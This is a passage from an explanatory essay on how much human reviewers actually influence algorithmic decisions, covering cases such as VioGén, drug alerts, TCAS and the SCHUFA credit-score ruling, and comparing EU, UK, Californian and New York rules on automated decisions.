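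The figure may still overstate the software's control, because the clerk entered the answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk could sometimes have changed the profile by choosing a different obstacle, and nobody would have recorded that as a departure. Poland withdrew the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that the profiling violated data-protection standards.

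Spanish police use a system called VioGén to decide how to protect women who report violence by a partner. An officer asks the woman questions, and the software scores her risk from none to extreme. The score determines her protection, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officers may overrule the score but, according to officials, accept it about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study for the same percentage. It isn't clear whether officials measured the rate again or repeated the study's figure.

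The 95% figure doesn't show that the police leave the decision to an algorithm, for the reason the two offices illustrate. Eticas, which audited VioGén from outside, draws that conclusion from the figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, and it may be true. But an officer who has just heard that a man threatened his wife with a knife doesn't need software to reach "high risk". A researcher told the BBC that there are no good answers on how officers use the tool in their decisions.

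The deaths are also hard to interpret. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, The New York Times found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. Whether the scores were useless depends on what share of all the women assessed scored that low. If it was 56%, the same as among those killed, the scores did not help predict who would die. If it was 90%, women with low scores were less likely to be killed, and many of the deaths were in that group because it was so large.

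Even a perfect override rule would do little for these 55 women unless officers used it to raise scores. A low score lets a busy officer do less, so inertia makes officers more likely to accept it. Spain announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

### Advice that people ignore

But there is also a large body of evidence that people resist advice from machines. The clearest everyday example is the alert a doctor sees when prescribing a drug that might interact with another or trigger an allergy. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. In Karen Nanji and colleagues' 2014 study of outpatient prescriptions, though, reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

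Judges can be just as independent. Virginia gave its judges risk scores for felony sentencing, hoping that they would send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that, in response to the scores, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But judges often departed from the scores, especially for young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, while judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

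In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls to a child-abuse hotline to help staff decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made it display wrong scores for some calls, creating something close to an experiment that nobody could run on purpose. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff evidently used the caller's account and the family's records, which they also had.

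These cases appear to be typical. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the question find "algorithm aversion", in which people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

These figures need the same care as the 95%, because a high override rate doesn't rule out influence. If doctors would always have prescribed a drug without an alert and still prescribe it 90% of the time with one, the alert has an influence of 0.1. That might be useful if the one patient in ten who doesn't get the drug would have had a fatal reaction. The Virginia judges often departed from the scores, but the scores still changed the sentences they gave.

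Reliance on AI advice is also hard to detect when the advice is usually right. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which doctors consulted with or without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot. The result does show that the chatbot caused no systematic change in what doctors wrote. But if its assessments were mostly what the doctors would have concluded anyway, the notes would look alike however heavily the doctors relied on it, and their reliance would show only when the chatbot was wrong.

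### Why some advice gets followed

Busy people may accept or ignore a computer's recommendation depending on which takes less effort. A doctor in a hurry can dismiss a drug alert with one click, while the easiest thing for a hurried Polish clerk was to leave the profile as it was. Workload alone is the usual explanation for people who accept whatever the computer recommends. It fits the 1.2-second denials reported at Cigna and the 20-second checks reported for Lavender, but it doesn't explain why overworked doctors dismiss drug alerts.

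This suggests that designers can change a system's influence a good deal by changing which response is easiest. A hospital that required doctors to type a reason before overriding an alert would probably see fewer overrides, including fewer appropriate ones. Having to justify a departure doesn't always stop people, though. Allegheny's staff had to go to a supervisor to depart from a high score, and they still resisted scores that were wrong.

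Blame may affect whether people follow advice more than paperwork does. If a Spanish officer lowers the protection of a woman with a medium score because he thinks she is in no danger, and her husband then kills her, the officer is responsible for that decision, whereas leaving the score alone would have followed the procedure. Raising a score is safer for him, but it uses officers that the station may not have. A doctor is responsible for the patient whether or not an alert appears, so following the alert gives less protection from blame. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but telling pilots that they were accountable didn't significantly change their performance. Perhaps careful people are more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

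The best predictor of whether people follow wrong advice may be whether they can see the error. The Allegheny staff had evidence about the family that didn't come from the software. Doctors may know things that a drug database doesn't, such as that a patient has taken the same two drugs for ten years without trouble. Radiologists given a wrong category for a mammogram had only the image, and they had the software because such images are hard to read. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical training, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check, and that explanations from the software don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

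The simulator students don't fit this account, since they had perfect gauges and obeyed the false prompts anyway. They were also steering, and looking away to check a gauge took more attention than obeying. So for people to reject bad advice, the error has to be easy to see. Familiarity with the system seems to matter too. Doctors learn to expect wrong or irrelevant drug alerts because they see so many, whereas the radiologists had just watched the software get ten images right.

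If this is correct, the influence of AI systems will tend to rise as they improve, and it will be highest where people are least able to check the advice. The harm from the remaining errors also goes unnoticed there.

### A warning that pilots must obey

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which detects other aircraft on a collision course. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilot then has about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. TCAS was designed as advice. The aircraft does nothing until a pilot moves the controls, so the pilot is in the loop.

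International rules require crews to follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A collision above Überlingen in southern Germany on July 1, 2002, showed why. A controller noticed late that a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging, and told the Russian crew to descend. Their TCAS instructed them to climb, but they followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two.

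On some Airbus aircraft since 2009, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself while the pilots watch and can disconnect it, so they are on the loop. This makes the system more direct on the three-position scale, but its influence has hardly changed. It was already close to one, because a crew that obeys the rule follows TCAS instructions to climb or descend. The remaining difference is that a pilot may react late or pull too gently and the autopilot doesn't, so the more direct version is probably safer.

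TCAS also shows that designers can have good reasons to want an influence of one. Each crew's instruction is safe only if the other crew follows its own, so a pilot who uses his own judgement makes the other aircraft's manoeuvre dangerous. VioGén's scores may have nearly as much influence over Spanish officers, but that is much harder to defend. Engineers can test TCAS in simulated encounters and see whether the aircraft miss each other, but nobody can learn whether a woman with a low score would have been safe with a different one.

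### Whether such advice counts as direct action

The argument for placing a system on the scale according to its influence, wherever its designers put the human, is that influence better shows how much harm the system could do. If reversing the output would reverse what happens in 95 cases out of 100, the system has an influence of 0.95, and the human isn't mediating much between it and the world. With a motor in the human's place, the influence would be 1. Some of the researchers behind the résumé experiment draw a similar conclusion about policy in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*. They argue that rules requiring a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions fall short, because people can't adequately spot and correct the bias in the advice.

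One reply is that influence is an average over ordinary cases, while a person's ability to refuse may matter most in extraordinary ones. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which ten are ordinary mistakes that would cost $1,000 each and one is a gross error that would cost $1 million. If every recommendation were carried out automatically, the loss would be $1,010,000. A clerk who rejects only the gross error agrees with the software 99.99% of the time, yet cuts the loss to $10,000.

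This reply works only for errors that are obvious to someone paying little attention. A tired clerk would probably notice a $1 million refund for a kettle, but the name of a man wrongly listed as a militant looks like every other name on the list. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine weren't lazy or foolish, and shutting down an engine is a serious step. Because the reply relies on reviewers catching obvious errors, an organisation that plants errors to test them should include some absurd ones.

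The other reply is about responsibility. A person who could have refused can be asked why she didn't, and she may take more care because she knows this. Removing her would leave only the designers and managers, who are further from the case and often harder to hold to account.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one way this can go wrong a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion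 was about their mistakes. The Uber operator in Tempe fits the pattern at least partly. She was convicted and the company faced no charges, but she had also been watching television.

Whether responsibility is a reason to keep the person therefore depends on whether they could realistically have refused. The Allegheny staff could, since they had their own evidence and a supervisor to take it to, but an officer with 20 seconds and a name could not. If he alone were held to account, his presence would protect only the system's makers. When estimating harm, it makes sense to treat advice with an influence near one as action, with an allowance for the obvious errors a person would stop. Blame has to be judged separately, because someone can be nearly powerless to prevent a bad outcome and still be the only person on record as responsible for it. The EU's highest court faced a version of this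 problem in 2023, when it had to decide whether a company that only supplies credit scores is itself making the decision.

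## When the law treats advice as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right covers only decisions, so it matters whether a credit score counts as one. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this right as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

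Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applications a month and nobody looks at them. The bank needs one of the three exceptions and has to give applicants meaningful information about the logic behind its decisions. Applicants can also generally ask for a human to reconsider. Suppose instead that the bank pays an employee to click "refuse" on each application the software has rejected. If her click counts as human involvement, the bank no longer decides "solely" by machine, and these requirements no longer apply. At the 1.2 seconds per case that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, she would need 20 minutes a month.

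A rule that applies only to decisions made solely by machine gives a company a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. If a lender does this, the same people are still refused loans, but they lose their right to an explanation and a second look.

European data protection authorities addressed this problem early, in their official guidance on Article 22. They warn companies against fabricating human involvement and ask for more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count. The authorities look at how much influence the human actually has, as Human Rights Watch did with weapons, so having an employee click would not exempt the bank from the ban.

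An inspector can check the employee's authority in her contract and see what data her screen shows, but can't as easily tell whether she influences the decisions. If she overturns ten refusals in 1,000, the software may be right about the other 990, or she may notice only obvious mistakes. The guidance sets no minimum rate of disagreement, probably for good reason, since she could meet any quota by overturning refusals at random.

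### The refused loan

The guidance deals with a reviewer inside the company that runs the software, but in the case that reached the Court of Justice, one company calculated the score and another refused the loan.

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan from how a group of people with similar characteristics has behaved. A woman whom the court calls OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase some that she believed was wrong.

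SCHUFA told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It would not disclose which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered this a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected it in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was already a decision under Article 22.

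The Wiesbaden court was worried that OQ would get no explanation from anyone. The lender had made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA had no duty to tell her if it hadn't made a decision itself.

The Court of Justice considered three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. They found the second condition met because SCHUFA's computers produce the score automatically. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. They concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

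The judges applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, not to the decision on the loan. An employee at the bank might read OQ's whole file before refusing her, but SCHUFA's calculation would be just as automatic. The employee's involvement matters only if it weakens the link between the score and the refusal. A bank therefore gains nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, because it still draws strongly on the score.

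One reason the judges gave was that if a score counted only as a preparatory step, the company that makes it would escape the rules even though the score largely settles the outcome. The ruling means that Article 22 bans such scoring unless an exception applies. The judges sent the case back to Wiesbaden. According to the law firm Michalsons, the remaining issue there was whether German law provided an exception.

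On the three-position scale, the bank's employee is in the loop, but the court's test depends on how much the score influences her. Part of the judges' reasoning, however, concerns scoring and lending being done by separate companies, so it is less clear what happens when a bank calculates its own scores and its employee refuses the loan. The bank then has all the information that OQ wanted and can provide it. But the employee is just as likely to rubber-stamp the score, so a court that took influence seriously would have little reason to treat the two arrangements differently.

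### How to prove that a lender "draws strongly" on a score

The Court of Justice didn't have to measure how banks respond to the score, because the Wiesbaden court had already described it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, points out that this factual finding made the score a decision. If a lender disputed such a finding, somebody would have to prove it.

The bank almost always refuses applicants with low scores, but this agreement is weaker evidence that the scores influence its decisions than it seems. The bank might have refused most of these applicants even with good scores, because their incomes are too small.

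The easiest proof is a written lending policy that requires the bank's employees to refuse anyone below a certain score. With such a policy, an investigator doesn't need to estimate how much the score affects the bank's decisions. Without one, the investigator could compare decisions just above and just below the score at which refusals jump.

Corrected errors would be even better evidence. Suppose SCHUFA confuses two people with the same name, corrects the mistake, and sends the bank the applicant's new score in the same week. If the bank usually changes its answer in such cases, it draws strongly on the score. But these cases are rare and mostly involve people who knew enough to complain.

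An applicant like OQ has none of this evidence. The bank holds the decisions and the scoring company holds the scores, so in practice a regulator or a court would have to demand both. Whether the scoring company's product legally counts as a decision also depends on what its customers do with it. The same score could be a decision at a bank with a strict cutoff but only information at a bank that interviews everybody. A scoring company might try to protect itself by making customers promise not to rely mainly on the score. That promise would be another nominal position, and an investigator should give it little weight, as with the job title of the employee who clicks "refuse".

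The court also set no threshold for a strong influence. An influence of 0.9 surely counts as strong and 0.1 surely doesn't, but a judge who found 0.4 would have little guidance.

### What Germany and the EU did next

German legislators responded by adding § 37a to the federal data protection act. The section took effect on November 20, 2026, and permits certain scoring that Article 22 would otherwise ban. Six days later, the German data protection authorities published their interpretation in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They consider the section directly applicable only to automated decisions. A score that merely informs a person falls outside the ban and needs only the same kind of legal basis as any other use of personal data.

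That could have restored the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer, since a company would escape the section's conditions by showing that a human decides. The authorities reduce this incentive by extending the reasoning behind Section 37a's lists of scoring criteria. They write that a company that justifies its scoring by its legitimate interests should take that reasoning into account whether or not the score serves an automated decision. If regulators and courts follow them, it will matter less whether a company's scores serve automated decisions.

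German courts are also still deciding how much people like OQ can find out about how their scores were calculated. Janal (2026) wrote in September, in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, that the Federal Court of Justice would announce its decision in four cases on October 21. The cases concern whether SCHUFA must explain how it arrived at a person's score, and in how much detail.

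The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 itself as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws presented in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a second change, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

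The second change would probably reduce the number of nominal reviewers, because a bank that could lawfully automate its loan decisions would have less reason to pay someone just to confirm them. The bank would still have to offer a human review to applicants who asked for one, and reviewers who saw only contested cases would have more time for each. But fewer people would benefit from a review, since many who are refused a loan never contest it.

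National governments have resisted at least part of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft from the Council of the EU (May 2026) again grants a right not to be subject to automated decisions and, like the Commission's version, keeps the word "solely".

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and that any line could still change. The original Article 22 therefore still applies as of December 2026.

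### Other ways to write the rule

Legislators elsewhere have tried different words for the point at which a machine's advice becomes a decision.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 GDPR | Decisions based "solely" on automated processing, including scores on which another company draws strongly | In force |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 5, 2026 |
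| California, privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | In force, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply |
| EU AI Act | Systems in listed fields, unless they don't materially influence decisions | Passed, but the main duties are postponed |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | In force, enforced since July 2023 |

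British legislators kept the GDPR's category of solely automated decisions but changed its definition and consequences. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Whoever judges whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, so the weight given to the score matters as well as the reviewer's job. The changes took effect on February 5, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Key data protection changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

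The ban now covers only significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. Clyde & Co's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) explains that a company may automate other decisions as long as people can put their case, get meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. A British bank can therefore automate openly more easily than a German one, so it gains less by pretending that a human decides, though the pretence could still let it avoid these safeguards. The British regulator has indicated that it may give priority to cases where companies are not transparent or fail to offer meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

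British police may also skip the safeguards for limited reasons, such as protecting national security, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards. By then the decision has taken effect, so this person is out of the loop for it, but may still limit the damage.

California's privacy agency wrote the most precise definition of a reviewer. Its regulations cover significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. They treat a technology as substantially replacing human decision-making if a company uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An inspector can check these requirements fairly easily.

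A reviewer can meet the Californian definition and still follow the software nearly every time. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people could pick whomever they liked, but the software still largely determined their choices. A recruiter who works like this is "involved", so the regulations don't apply to the tool. An earlier draft would have covered it, because that draft included technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The agency dropped that wording in 2025 after businesses objected that it covered too much. The objection was fair, since a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by exam marks can also be a key factor.

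On paper, the EU's AI Act comes closest to a test of influence. It classes AI systems as high-risk in certain fields, including hiring, credit and policing. A system in one of these fields is exempt from that label if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers only narrow kinds of task, such as preparing material for an assessment or improving work that a human has already finished. Any system in these fields that profiles people remains high-risk, however little influence its maker claims it has, so a company can't get a credit score exempted by adding a human reviewer.

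But the makers of the systems carry out the assessment themselves, and they have an obvious interest in finding the influence immaterial. If software sorts job applications into two folders and the recruiter opens only one, the software has decided who gets an interview, even though the sorting might look like preparation.

Makers of high-risk systems must also design them for effective human oversight, so that the people in charge can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Britain's English-test scandal, in which two members of staff confirmed results from broken software, is a reason not to expect too much from the second person. The Act also requires companies that use high-risk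 systems to assign trained and competent people to oversee them, but it doesn't require those people to catch any particular share of errors.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the part of the omnibus that deals with AI, in force since July according to Cornelißen, postponed them. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for systems in the listed fields. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the amendments as a simplification meant to preserve fundamental rights protections. For now, though, a company that sells hiring software in Europe has no duty under the Act to make human oversight of it effective.

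### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York City offers the best evidence of how companies behave when they can decide for themselves whether a rule covers their software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

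The city's consumer and worker protection department then defined that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer awards 25 points each for a software score, a degree, work experience and references. The software score counts no more than any other criterion, so the law doesn't cover the tool. But if 200 people apply and nearly all of them have the degree, the experience and good references, they get about the same marks on those three criteria, and the software score almost alone determines who gets an interview.

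Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit.

The researchers called this "null compliance" rather than mass avoidance because outsiders can't tell why an employer published no audit. Some employers may not use such tools, some may use them but have concluded that a human makes the decision, and some may be breaking the law. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone. If 300 of the 391 employers used influential software, 94% of those 300 published no audit. If only 30 did, the figure was 40%. An employer whose audit reveals a large gap between groups also has a reason not to publish it, since doing so could invite a discrimination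 lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The city has also done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Weak enforcement can explain much of the silence, even if no company used nominal reviewers to avoid the law. New York is therefore better evidence that a law fails when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them than that they evade it this way.

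### When the human excuses the tool

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks the problem is not only one of wording. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for meaningful human input. Green objects that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't judge the quality of algorithmic advice or reliably correct it.

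If so, Green argues, the policies fail to help and also do harm. They let an agency adopt a flawed or controversial tool because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes, and let the agency and the vendor blame that human when things go wrong. In a 2016 case that fits this argument, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, with written warnings about the scores' limits, partly because the scores would not determine the sentence and judges would keep their discretion. The judge's nominal role thus helped make the tool acceptable, although nobody had shown that judges could recognise a wrong score.

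Green's evidence doesn't show that human oversight is worthless. Some hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores, which suggests that some people in some offices do catch errors. A government that removed oversight because of Green's paper might end up with the same flawed tools and nobody watching them.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, Allegheny could cite its staff's record as evidence for its tool, and Wisconsin would have had to test its judges first. The proposal is for governments, however, and it is less clear who would approve a private bank's scoring system. A regulator could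 require the same evidence from the bank, but without the public debate that Green wants.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whose nine roles for humans DiNapoli borrowed for the weapons debate, are less sceptical about human involvement. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that legislators should decide what role a human will play before requiring one. They warn legislators against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. A badly designed system can just as easily combine their weaknesses, for example when the machine misses context and the person is too bored to supply it.

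Specifying the human reviewer's role would change what Article 22 demands of a bank. If she is there to correct errors, she needs evidence that the score doesn't already include, such as the applicant's recent payslips, and enough time to read it. If she is there to justify the decision to the applicant, she needs to know why the score is low, which SCHUFA refused to tell OQ. If she is there to treat applicants with dignity, she has to listen to them, even if this rarely changes the result. Each role needs different people, training and information. The GDPR's phrase "human intervention" could mean any of these roles, and a bank free to choose will presumably choose the cheapest. A legislator who wants errors corrected could name that purpose in the rule and require the bank to plant false scores among the real ones and report how many its reviewers find.
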